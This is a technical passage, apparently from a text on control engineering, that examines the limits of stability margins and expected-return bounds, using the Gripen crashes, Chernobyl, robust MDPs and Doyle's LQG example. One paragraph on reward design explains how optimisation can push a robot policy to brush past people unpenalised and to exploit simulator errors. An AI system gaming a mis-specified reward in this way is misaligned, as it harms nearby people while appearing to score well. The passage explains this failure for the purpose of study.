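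The margins do not show this. For leans below about 1.43, the command stays within the limit, so the loop behaves exactly like the linear model and has the same margins as before. Stein states the general rule that an unstable plant with a bounded control signal can be stable only locally, meaning from starting states close enough to the operating point. Reachability analysis computes the set of states from which the plant can still recover, which in this example is the interval between −5 and 5.

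Disturbances shrink the safe region further. In the linear loop, a steady disturbance of 1 causes a lean of 2, and holding that lean takes a push of 1.4. If the push is limited to 1, the disturbance cancels it and the state grows by 20% per step, as if there were no controller.

Aircraft actuators also have a maximum speed, and this can be more dangerous because it adds delay. If the controller commands a sine wave that requires more than the maximum speed, the control surface falls behind, chases the command at full speed, and turns round only when the command comes back to meet it. Its motion becomes a triangle wave that lags the command. Once the surface is moving at full speed all the time, the lag is

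arccos(π/(2r)),

where r is the peak speed commanded divided by the maximum speed. At r = 2 the lag is 38 degrees, which uses up most of a 45-degree phase margin, and at r = 3 it is 58 degrees. For small commands it is zero.

The lag depends on the size of the command, so careful testing can miss it. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), a report on accidents in which pilot and aircraft work against each other, describes a test of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter. The backup cut the speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The crew knew the risk, so they approached a refuelling tanker in small steps, and the aircraft handled very well to within about five feet of the basket. On contact it pitched up so violently that it rose above the tanker's tail before the probe came free. Recordings from a later test with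 a similar outcome showed that the pilot's stick movements tripled in size in the last seconds before contact, as the precision required went from feet to inches.

### The Gripen crashes

On 2 February 1989, a prototype of Saab's JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter that is unstable at subsonic speeds, crashed while landing. The official conclusions were still pending when Stein gave his lecture that December. Based on press reports, he said that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

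Aerogrammet's *Okontrollerbar tippsvängning orsakade JAS-haveriet* (1989), published in March in a staff newsletter from one of the companies in the Gripen consortium, summarized the conclusion of Sweden's accident investigation board. Late in the landing, the nose began to swing up and down, and the swings grew beyond control. The pilot made larger stick movements than the designers had assumed when they sized the control system, and this exceeded the stability margins at the critical frequency. A parallel inquiry by the manufacturers found that the control laws were poorly suited to pitch control at low speed and delayed the pilot's commands so much that he fell out of step with the aircraft.

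The newsletter's account of the two findings doesn't mention the speed of the control surfaces. Saturation of the actuators would be consistent with the delay, and Stein wrote in a note added in 2003 that the accident "was indeed attributed" to oscillations involving saturated actuators. The March 1989 summary supports only the part of this explanation in which large commands pushed the loop past its stability margins.

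The evidence on surface speed is much stronger for a second crash, during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The accident board's report, *Rapport ML 1993:3* (Statens haverikommission, 1993), reconstructs it from the flight recorder. Coming out of a slow turn, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings, and the aircraft rolled too far. His corrections drove the surfaces at their maximum speed, the response fell further behind the stick, and each correction made the next error larger. About two and a half seconds after he began to leave the turn, the aircraft was out of control. He ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city. About fifteen people reported injuries, mostly minor.

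The cockpit had a warning for control surfaces moving at their maximum speed, but the software delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms. This one appeared only after the pilot had lost control. Saab's engineers knew that extreme stick movements could pitch the aircraft beyond recovery, but they had judged the margin sufficient because they did not expect a pilot to fly that way. The board considered this judgement reasonable, but thought Saab's knowledge of saturated surfaces should have prompted a deeper analysis.

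Stein says the two crashes had similar causes. The board partly agrees, blaming defects in the control system for both. But a parliamentary commission concluded that different defects had contributed to each, according to *Positivt innehåll* (1994), an article in the Swedish air force's magazine, FV-nytt.

All of this can happen even when the calculated margins are good. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997) write in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* that the control system of an unstable fighter like the Gripen typically provides 45 degrees of phase margin, and that saturation drastically reduces it. A pilot who corrects what he sees also acts as a second controller, adding another loop around the first. The board notes that the figures in military specifications mostly describe an aircraft whose pilot is not actively steering, and that pilots can often perform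 a task well in an aircraft that fails the specification and can perform it badly in one that meets it.

Saab's remedy was new software. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, it contained eleven filters that limit the effect of stick movements when the surfaces approach their maximum speed, and it removed the phase delay that rapid commands had caused. Hess and Snell (1997), in *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*, proposed a general design method that also uses speed limiters in software. Lauvdal and Murray (1999), in *Stabilization of a Pitch Axis Flight Control Experiment with Input Rate Saturation*, changed the form of the controller. On a laboratory rig at Caltech, their controller, whose gains varied with time, kept the loop stable under speed limits that made a linear controller unstable.

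Related methods, called anti-windup, are used with controllers that add up past errors. While an actuator is at its limit, this sum keeps growing, so the controller keeps driving the actuator long after it should have stopped. Anti-windup methods limit the sum's growth until the actuator can respond again.

### A plant outside the set

Engineers cannot determine from the model alone whether the real plant belongs to the uncertainty set, so they need measurements from the hardware.

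The Gripen that crashed in 1993 was the first production aircraft and differed from the prototypes on which Saab had tested the control system. It was considerably lighter, which made it more sensitive in pitch. Its stick needed less force and could move further sideways, so the pilot could command a faster roll than the tests had covered. Its weight was also unevenly distributed. To compensate in the last turn, the pilot had to hold the stick slightly to the right, which left less travel before the stop. The accident board could not determine how much each difference mattered, but concluded that together they had influenced the crash. It also found that nobody had clearly defined how much an aircraft could differ from the tested configuration before Saab had to repeat the tests.

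Even a single aircraft changes from flight to flight. Stein notes that the frequency at which a fighter's fuselage bends varies with its fuel, payload and manoeuvre. Tormalm and Bergström (2000), in *The Use of Desktop Simulations in the Carefree Manoeuvring Flight Test Program*, describe how Saab later handled the many loads that a Gripen can carry under its wings. Engineers sorted the combinations into four classes by mass, inertia and aerodynamics, and concentrated the flight tests on a few extreme loads at the borders between classes. This makes the uncertainty set explicit, but it relies on no load inside a class behaving worse than those at its edges.

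### Stable, but past the limit

Many machines have a boundary they must never cross, such as a wall or the angle at which a wing stalls, and a machine with a stable control loop can still cross it. In the running example, a sustained disturbance of 1 takes the state through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. If the plant breaks at a lean of 1.6, it breaks on the third step.

An engineer can calculate the worst case exactly by adding up the absolute values of the states that follow a single disturbance of 1, which here gives 2. If the state starts from zero, no disturbance that stays between −1 and 1 can push its magnitude above that sum. This peak bound weakens quickly under model mismatch. If the true a is 1.6, the sum is 10.

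Commands can cause overshoot too, and with an unstable plant some of it may be unavoidable. Suppose the controller should move the state from 0 to 1 and pushes in proportion to the remaining error, with u = 0.7(1 − x). The state goes to 0.7, 1.05 and 1.225, and settles at 1.4. The plant multiplies the effect of each push by 1.2 at every later step, so the state stays bounded only if the pushes sum to zero after each is divided by 1.2^t, where t is the step at which it acts. The first push is positive, so a later one must be negative. Since each push is proportional to the error, the error must also change sign, which means that the state overshoots. A different gain changes the size of the overshoot but cannot remove it. Designers can reduce it by shaping the command before it enters the loop.

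Stein's simulated X-29 controller overshot small commands by about 100%, so a one-degree command briefly produced a two-degree response. The loop remained stable throughout, and he attributes the overshoot to the unavoidably high peak sensitivity.

The Gripen has a separate function that keeps the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the load on the structure within limits whatever the pilot does with the stick. Tormalm and Bergström report that Saab tested this function by simulating large batches of manoeuvres on desktop computers, finding the ones that came closest to breaking the limits, and using its limited flying hours on those. Such a search can find a violation, but proving that none exists requires a peak bound or a reachability calculation.

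### Controllers that tolerate no error of their own

Rounding and component tolerances introduce small errors in the controller's coefficients too. These errors are harmless in the running example because a wide range of gains stabilises the plant. But Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya showed in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997) that controllers from several well-known optimal and robust design methods can fail after tiny changes in their coefficients.

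In one example, a sixth-order controller for the plant (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2) is designed so that the loop stays stable even if its gain rises by a factor of 3.5. The controller has fourteen coefficients, ranging in size from 3 to about 383,000. Changing them by about two ten-millionths of their combined size can destabilise the loop. That measure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the smallest coefficient on its own can rise by about 5% before the loop becomes unstable. Other coefficients are far more sensitive, and lowering one of them from 39,383 to 39,348, a change of less than 0.1%, makes the loop unstable.

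A fuller check of the margins would have shown that this controller is fragile. The loop tolerates a large rise in gain, but it becomes unstable if the gain falls by just 0.1%. Its frequency response therefore passes within about a thousandth of −1, and its peak sensitivity is around 1,000. The design method had optimised the upper gain margin by making the other margins worse.

Pertti Mäkilä and others made similar points in reply. They argued that the fragility came from one-sided design criteria and the way the controller was written, not from optimal control itself. A high-order controller written as a single ratio of polynomials is often very sensitive to rounding, but the same controller built from a chain of small blocks can be much less sensitive.

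A good disk margin covers any controller error that multiplies the loop response by a factor close to 1, because such a factor has the same effect on the loop whether it comes from the plant or the controller. But a small error in a controller coefficient can change the response a lot, and the margin doesn't protect against that. Engineers therefore need to recompute the margins with the rounded coefficients that the machine will use.

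### Failed parts and wrong operating points

If a sensor or actuator stops working, the loop gain drops to zero. For an unstable plant, zero gain always lies outside the gain margin, because the plant needs some feedback to stay stable.

Stein estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails at a rate of one in a thousand to one in ten thousand per operating hour. Designers therefore use several copies of the control system and a voting scheme. With 2f + 1 channels, the working channels can outvote up to f failed ones. If three channels fail independently at one in ten thousand per hour, the chance that two of them fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million.

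That figure assumes that the copies fail independently. A design error in the software affects every copy at once, leaving no correct copies to outvote the faulty ones. The X-29 therefore carried three analogue backup channels with simpler control laws beside its three digital ones, and the Airbus A320 uses different processors and separately written software in its main channels.

A control system can also meet its stability margins around the wrong operating point. If the sensor in the running example reads 1 too high, the controller holds the state at −1.4 instead of 0, with exactly the same margins. The error is in the target, much as it is when a learned policy is trained on a mis-stated reward.

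Stein's gravest example is the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. He describes his interpretation of it as simplified and his own. The reactor was unstable at low power because more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules therefore prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat. During preparations for a test, an operator forgot to switch on the automatic power control, and power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, and the automatic control then held it there with only six to eight rods left in the core. The rules required at least thirty.

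The controller was succeeding in the narrow sense that it kept power at its set value, but it had almost no means left to counter a disturbance. When the test cut the flow of steam to a turbine, steam built up in the core. The controller drove in its rods at full speed, but they had too little effect and moved too slowly. Power rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rated output.

No component had failed. The operators had switched off automatic shutdown circuits that could have saved the plant. Stein faults the designers for relying on written rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable range when they could have built hardware to enforce those rules.

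## What does a bound on expected return certify?

A bound on expected return certifies that a policy's average score is at least some number. The proof takes as given a reward, a discount factor γ, and either one model of the plant or a set of them. For a policy π on a plant P, the expected return is

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and E is the average over runs. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that gives a convenient scale from 0 to 100.

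### How much a wrong model can change the return

Suppose an engineer calculates a policy's return on a simulator whose transition probabilities (the chances of moving from each state to each other state) are slightly wrong. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the real return can differ from the calculated one. The error at a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each next state, and ε is the largest such error. If ε is 0.02, the simulator assigns at most 1% of the probability at any state to the wrong next states, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

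The proof compares the two returns one step at a time. Let v(s) be the real return from state s and v̂(s) the simulated one, and assume that the rewards are the same in both. The immediate rewards then cancel, which leaves

v(s) − v̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′)[v(s′) − v̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] v̂(s′),

where the sums run over next states s′, and P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities. If D is the largest difference in return at any state, the first term is at most γD. In the second term, at most ε/2 of the probability moves, and moving it changes the return by at most the full scale of 1/(1 − γ). So D is at most γD + γε/(2(1 − γ)), and solving for D gives

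D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, this is 99 on a scale of 100. A simulator that is 99% right at every step therefore gives almost no guarantee about the real return. Limiting the difference to one point would require an ε of about 0.0002.

Part of the problem is the proof. It lets a fresh 1% of the probability go wrong at every step, and after a hundred steps more than all of it has gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much of the two predictions still agrees. At least 99% of the agreement survives each step, so at least 0.99^t of it is left after t steps. Their bound for equal rewards is

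D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which comes to about 49.7 in the example.

This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a plant with two states reaches it exactly. The plant is a machine that earns 1 per step forever in the simulator. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The simulated return is 100 and the real one is about 50.3. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this result to argue that improvements must come from how engineers train the simulator, not from a better proof.

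Engineers usually want to know how much they lose by optimising a policy on the wrong model, which is a harder question. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. In the example, this limit is 99.5 points out of 100.

The lemma is even weaker for a plant without noise. In the running example with k = 0.7, a simulator with a = 1.2 takes a lean of 1 to 0.5, and a plant with a = 1.21 takes it to 0.51. Those are different states, so the predictions don't overlap and ε has its maximum value of 2. Yet the return only changes from −1.92 to −1.95. For smooth physical plants, a useful bound has to depend on how far apart the predicted states are.

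### The worst plant in a set

A robust Markov decision process represents model error as an uncertainty set of transition probabilities, and solving it means finding the policy that performs best in the worst case over that set. Researchers have studied such problems since the 1970s. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to solve a large class of them.

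Consider a walking robot with two gaits. It earns 1 per step with the fast gait, 0.9 with the slow one, and nothing after a fall, because it cannot get up. The engineer estimates a 0.001 chance of falling per step for both gaits, but has tested the slow one far more thoroughly. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Gait | Reward per step | Range for the chance of a fall | Return at the estimate | Return in the worst case |
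|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 to 0.02 | 91 | 34 |
| Slow | 0.9 | 0 to 0.002 | 82 | 75 |

Ordinary optimisation chooses the fast gait and robust optimisation chooses the slow one. Robust optimisation guarantees that the slow gait's expected return is at least 75 if the true chance of a fall is within the range.

With more states and actions, nobody can list every policy like this. The robust Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps:

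v(s) = max over actions a of min over P in the set for (s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) v(s′)].

The value of a state is the highest expected return that a policy can guarantee if an imaginary opponent sees each action and then picks the worst transition probabilities for it. To solve the equation, a computer starts with a guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the walking robot's value starts at zero, the fast gait looks better for the first seven rounds, because they count rewards from only a few steps ahead. From the eighth round on, the slow gait looks better, and the value rises towards 75.

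Engineers often build the uncertainty set from data by including every plant close enough to an estimate, so the set contains the real plant only with some probability. The guarantee then also holds only with some probability, as Grand-Clément (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the data have a 95% chance of producing a set that contains the real plant, the bound has at least a 95% chance of being true.

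### Choosing the worst case state by state

The robust Bellman equation works because the opponent can choose the worst case at each state independently of the other states. This property of the uncertainty set is called rectangularity because, in a rectangle, the choice of one coordinate does not restrict the other. A set is s-rectangular if the choices at different states are independent, and (s, a)-rectangular if the choices for different actions at the same state are also independent.

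Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 10 metres per second flies 1,000 metres in a straight line and then returns, in a constant wind of up to 5 metres per second along the route. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back, so the trip takes at most 200 + 67 = 267 seconds. A rectangular set lets the opponent choose the wind separately for each leg, so it includes a headwind both ways, which makes the trip take 400 seconds. The guarantee is still true, but a drone with a battery that lasts 300 seconds would fail the test even though it can always complete the trip.

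In the running example, the bound is −2.67 whether a is fixed or can change at each step. The set is not rectangular, because one unknown value of a between 1.0 and 1.4 applies at every state. But with k = 0.7, the highest value is the worst one at every state, so an opponent who could change a at each step would always pick 1.4.

Without rectangularity, even checking a fixed policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a round trip along a given set of one-way roads can visit every city exactly once. This problem is NP-hard, as is computing μ.

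The puzzle becomes a question about returns if each city is a state and a traveller receives a reward of 1 for each visit to the home city and nothing elsewhere. The traveller makes no decisions. The opponent sets the chance of taking each road, and the chances on the roads into each city must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out. The opponent lowers the return by keeping the traveller away from home as long as possible. With n cities, the rule about incoming roads limits the average time between visits home to n steps, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is about 1.54 for ten cities and γ = 0.9. The return reaches this bound only if every trip home takes exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all the cities. A fast way to tell whether the worst-case return reaches this bound would therefore solve the puzzle. The set isn't rectangular because the rule about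 incoming roads links the choices at different cities.

The best policy may also need memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, after which the plant returns to the start. The engineer does not know which action is better. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin each time and guarantees a return of 2.37. A policy that remembers the result of its first try guarantees 4.29. Policies without memory are sufficient if the set is s-rectangular and also convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its plants.

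### What researchers can compute now

Recent proofs show that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, solves some rectangular problems efficiently when γ is fixed. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers (s, a)-rectangular sets that limit the error in each individual probability. It proves that the algorithm finds the exact answer in a number of arithmetic steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that the same algorithm runs in polynomial time for any (s, a)-rectangular set described by linear inequalities. If γ can vary, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open problem.

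For s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random, which makes each step of the calculation harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) shows how to reduce each step to a few simple subproblems. The resulting algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and often only slightly slower than solving the same problem without uncertainty.

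Several policies can share the best worst-case return and still perform very differently on the other plants. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the plant starts in a state with no reward. One action moves it to a rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action ever reaches the rewarding state, and every policy is optimal with a return of 0. The second action is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always choosing the second action gives a return of 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

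Abate and colleagues propose breaking such ties by choosing a policy such that no other does at least as well on every plant and better on at least one. They tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a slippery grid, where each move came in two versions with the same worst case. PRISM, a widely used verification program, mostly kept whichever version came first in the file, so it chose the better version in 21% to 90% of states, depending on the order. Solving the problem again for the best case, among only the tied policies, raised this to 100% and at most about doubled the running time.

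### Worst over plants, average over runs

The goal in a robust Markov decision process is still to optimize an average over runs, but on the worst plant. Ho and colleagues describe a decision maker with this goal as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", meaning cautious about unknown odds but indifferent to how the results spread around their mean.

For the walking robot, the slow gait is optimal in the worst case, with a guaranteed return of 75. If the chance of a fall is 0.002 per step, the robot falls within 1,000 steps in 86% of runs. This is consistent with the guarantee because, with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead has almost no weight in the return. The section after next covers the more serious case in which the state grows without limit but discounting keeps this from showing in the return.

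Even with a high guaranteed mean, some runs can score very badly. Suppose a run scores between 0 and 100, and a theorem guarantees a mean of at least 99 on every plant in the set. The mean shortfall from 100 is then at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least a positive level c is at most its mean divided by c. A score of zero is a shortfall of 100, so its probability is at most 1/100.

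The theorem therefore allows 1% of runs to score zero, as long as all the others score 100. In 10,000 runs, that is 100 lost machines. It also allows 2% of runs to score 50 or less. To limit zero scores to one in a million using the mean alone, the engineer would have to guarantee a mean of 99.9999. To establish this with the simulation lemma at γ = 0.99, the engineer would need a simulator with a total error ε of no more than about two parts in a hundred million, even if the policy never failed in simulation.

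A controller can also have a high mean return over all starting states and still always fail from one of them. If a robot starts on ice in 1% of runs and always falls there, its mean return over all starts can still be 99. The robust Bellman equation avoids this problem by giving a separate bound for each starting state, but each one still bounds an average over chance events after the start.

### Limits on the bad runs

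An engineer who cares about the worst runs can measure them directly with the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR at level λ is the mean return of the worst fraction λ of runs. If 1% of runs score zero and the rest score 100, the mean is 99, the CVaR at 5% is 80 and the CVaR at 1% is zero. For the walking robot with the slow gait and a fall chance of 0.002, the mean is 75, but the CVaR at 5% is only about 11. The worst 5% of runs are those in which the robot falls within about the first 26 steps.

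CVaR is itself a worst-case mean. Grand-Clément shows that the CVaR at level λ equals the lowest expected return an opponent can cause if it can multiply the probability of any whole run by at most 1/λ. At λ = 5%, the opponent can make a bad run up to twenty times as likely. This limit applies to the whole run, so the opponent's changes at one step restrict its changes at later steps. The uncertainty set is therefore not rectangular, and the problem is generally hard to solve. Applying CVaR separately at each step restores the simple equations, but the result is no longer the CVaR of the total return.

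Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, prove bounds on both the mean and the tails of the total reward for neural-network controllers. Sensor noise corrupts the state that the controller sees, and the run ends when the plant reaches a final state. They look for a function h of the state, called a reward martingale, that forecasts the reward still to come. Suppose that at every state before the end, the average of the next reward plus the next value of h is at least the current value of h. Then the reward collected so far plus h never decreases on average, so the expected total reward is at least h at the start minus the largest value of h at any final state. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound.

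The walking robot illustrates the method if we drop the discounting and end each run at the first fall. We set h to 450 while the robot is upright and 0 after a fall. With a fall chance of 0.002, the next reward plus the average next value of h is 0.9 + 0.998 × 450 = 450, which equals h, so the expected total reward is exactly 450. With a smaller chance of falling, this sum exceeds 450, so 450 is a lower bound for every plant in the set.

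Nobody can guess h for a realistic plant, so Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to represent it. A program checks whether the conditions hold over the whole state space. If they don't, it adds the points where they fail to the training data, retrains the network and checks again. In tests on four standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, the proven bounds closely enclosed the simulation results.

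The same function h also limits the probability of a very low total reward. If h cannot jump too far in one step, and long runs are exponentially rare, the probability that the total is at most c is no more than

A + B exp(−Cc²),

for every c below the proven lower bound on the mean, where A, B and C are positive constants. This gives information that the mean alone doesn't, although the limit can never fall below A. The method assumes that the engineer knows the plant and the distribution of the noise. It therefore covers bad luck with the sensors, but a plant that differs from the model is outside the proof.

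A chance constraint limits the probability of a specific event. For example, an engineer may require that at most 1% of runs include a fall within the first 1,000 steps, however fast the robot moves in the other runs. Meeting that limit requires a fall chance of about 0.00001 per step, 200 times lower than the worst case for the slow gait.

A return can express the same requirement if the engineer chooses a suitable reward. Suppose a run earns 1 at the end of 1,000 steps if the robot has not fallen, and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected return is then the probability of not falling, so a lower bound of 0.99 for every plant in the set is the same as the chance constraint. But most rewards combine speed, energy use and falls in one number, and a bound on the expected return then does not show how often the robot falls.

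### What a stability proof leaves out

A bound on return covers how well the controller performs, which a stability proof does not. In the running example with a = 1.2, the gains k = 0.25 and k = 2.15 both produce a stable loop in which the size of the lean shrinks by 5% per step. With the reward −(x² + u²), a starting lean of 1 and γ = 0.9, their returns are about −5.7 and −30. The first controller corrects the lean too weakly, and the second uses a lot of effort pushing it from side to side. A guaranteed return of at least −2.67 rules out both.

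Stability can even be the wrong goal. In Mountain Car, one of the test problems that Zhi and colleagues use, a car sits in a valley and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gather speed. With a little friction, a controller that never uses the engine leaves the car at rest at the bottom, which is a stable equilibrium even though the car has failed the task. If the reward is mainly for reaching the top, a lower bound on the return can certify that the car gets there.

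Unlike the stability margins, the definition of return doesn't require a linear plant or an operating point. The return is a sum along whatever path the plant takes, so if the model includes an actuator's limit, the return includes the limit's effects. The states can also be discrete. Ho and colleagues list uses of robust Markov decision processes in medical treatment, hospital management, production planning and energy systems. A patient's health or a warehouse's stock may have no natural resting point for a controller to restore, but an engineer can still score the outcome of each decision.

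### When the reward is wrong

A bound on expected return applies to the reward function the engineer wrote down. If that function does not match what the engineer wanted, the bound still holds, but the controller can do the wrong thing.

Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per metre and loses ten points per collision. A careful policy covers 100 metres in a shift without hitting anything and scores 100. A hasty policy covers 120 metres with one collision and scores 110, so optimisation selects it. A theorem might guarantee that the hasty policy scores at least 105 on every floor surface in the uncertainty set, but the robot would still hit something in every shift. The collision penalty is too small. Any penalty above 20 points would make the careful policy score higher, but the engineer could not learn this from the theorem.

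The bound is also hard to interpret on its own. Grand-Clément notes that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change which policy is best. These changes do alter the guaranteed return. If a robot earns 0.99 per step for being switched on and up to 0.01 for useful work, then with γ = 0.99 a robot that never works has a return of 99 out of a possible 100. An engineer therefore has to compare the bound with a useless policy's return under the same rewards.

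Grand-Clément's notes mostly treat the rewards as known and only the transition probabilities as uncertain, but they also cover uncertain rewards, which Grand-Clément describes as somewhat easier to handle. Allowing for uncertain rewards can correct a badly chosen penalty. If the delivery robot's engineer specifies that the penalty for a collision is somewhere between 10 and 100 points, the hasty policy's worst-case score is 20, and robust optimisation selects the careful policy.

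Varying the collision penalty can't correct for collisions that the reward omits. If the robot's bumper doesn't register contact with a person's leg, and the reward counts only the collisions that the bumper registers, then that contact goes unpenalised at every penalty in the range. Optimisation can make this worse, because a policy that brushes past people's legs saves time and loses no points, so the search for a higher return leads towards it. Training in simulation favours behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors for the same reason.

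## Can the controller with the best expected return be on the edge of instability?

For some plants, the controller with the best expected return is so close to instability that it becomes unstable if an actuator delivers just over 1% more than the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows this with a plant that has only two state variables. Engineers had hoped to prove that LQG, a popular design method, guarantees some stability margin, but the paper shows that it doesn't.

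Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control applies when the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic in the states and commands, and normally distributed noise disturbs both the plant and its sensors. An engineer can then calculate the controller with the lowest average cost, and therefore the highest expected return. In this controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from the noisy measurements, and a fixed set of gains turns the estimate into a command. If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the controller needs no filter. This case is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which does have good stability margins in continuous time.

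### Doyle's two-state plant

The plant obeys

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

and the only sensor measures y = x₁ + v. Left alone, both states grow exponentially. The random disturbance w has intensity σ and pushes both states equally, and v is sensor noise with intensity 1. The number m is the true gain of the actuator, which the model takes to be exactly 1. The controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how heavily the cost penalises the state.

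The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference between the measurement and the estimate of x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The closed loop has four state variables, two in the plant and two in the filter. Its motions are combinations of terms e^(st), where s is a root of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df] = 0.

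The loop is stable if every root has a negative real part, which is possible only if every coefficient is positive. Only the last two coefficients depend on m, and they give two conditions:

m < 1 + 1/(df)

m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df)

For q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. Meeting the lower limit does not guarantee stability, and a full stability test raises it to 0.93. If the actuator is 1% too strong, some deviations never die out, and if it is 2% too strong, they double about every 16 time units. As q and σ grow, both limits approach 1, so the tolerated error can be arbitrarily small.

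The loop response also shows a small stability margin. At zero frequency, L is −100/101, which is 1/101 away from −1, so the peak sensitivity is at least 101. By comparison, the X-29's peak sensitivity was 2.7 at Mach 0.9.

The objective is part of the explanation. If x₂ = −x₁, the penalty on the state is zero and x₁ stays constant under the first equation. Removing such a deviation barely improves the objective, so the optimal controller removes it very slowly, at a rate of 0.13 per time unit, while the fastest motion decays at 7.9. This would be harmless if the controller had exact measurements of both states, because the same gains would then tolerate any increase in m or a decrease to a fifth of its nominal value. But the filter uses m = 1 to predict the effect of each command. If m differs, the prediction error enters the state estimate, which the controller uses to choose the next command.

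### The same result from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can find the same fragile controller without using the plant's equations in the policy. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) used Doyle's plant with commands updated every tenth of a second and set both the state penalty and the disturbance variance to 1,000. Their policy was a small linear system with four adjustable numbers. The search drew 30,000 random sets of starting values for these numbers, took 100 steps from each in the direction that most increased the return, and kept the best policy.

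| | Optimal LQG controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Actuator gains for which the loop is stable | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.963 to 1.011 |
| Phase margin | 0.07° | 0.33° |

The learned policy has a cost within 8.3% of the optimum and tolerates slightly more error than the optimal controller. But a policy trained on one robot could still destabilise another of the same type whose motor is 2% stronger.

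Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the return and its gradient exactly from the plant's equations, whereas a practical algorithm would estimate them from simulated or real runs. Because the calculation was exact, sampling error can't have caused the fragility, so it must come from the objective. The calculation doesn't show how close to instability a practical algorithm's controller would be when data is limited.

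The second example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. The optimal controller has four internal states, but the policy was limited to three, so the search could not reach the optimum. In 25 trials the costs were between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. The disk margins ranged from one that covers gain errors of about 1% to one that covers gain increases of 31%. Policies with nearly the same return thus differed greatly in how much error they could tolerate, and an engineer could not have identified the more tolerant ones from their returns.

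### Noise outside the loop, error inside it

In Doyle's example, training a policy against stronger disturbances makes it less robust, though an engineer might expect the opposite. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that the margins shrink as the variance of the disturbance grows. According to the formula for m, if q = 60, raising σ from 60 to 6,000 raises d from 10 to about 79 and reduces the tolerated increase in actuator gain from 1% to 0.13%.

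This happens because noise enters the loop from outside. Its strength does not depend on what the controller does, so it cannot make a stable linear loop unstable. In the running example, x(t+1) = (a − bk)x(t) plus noise, and the factor a − bk is the same however strong the noise is. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and noise of variance W, the average of x² + u² is

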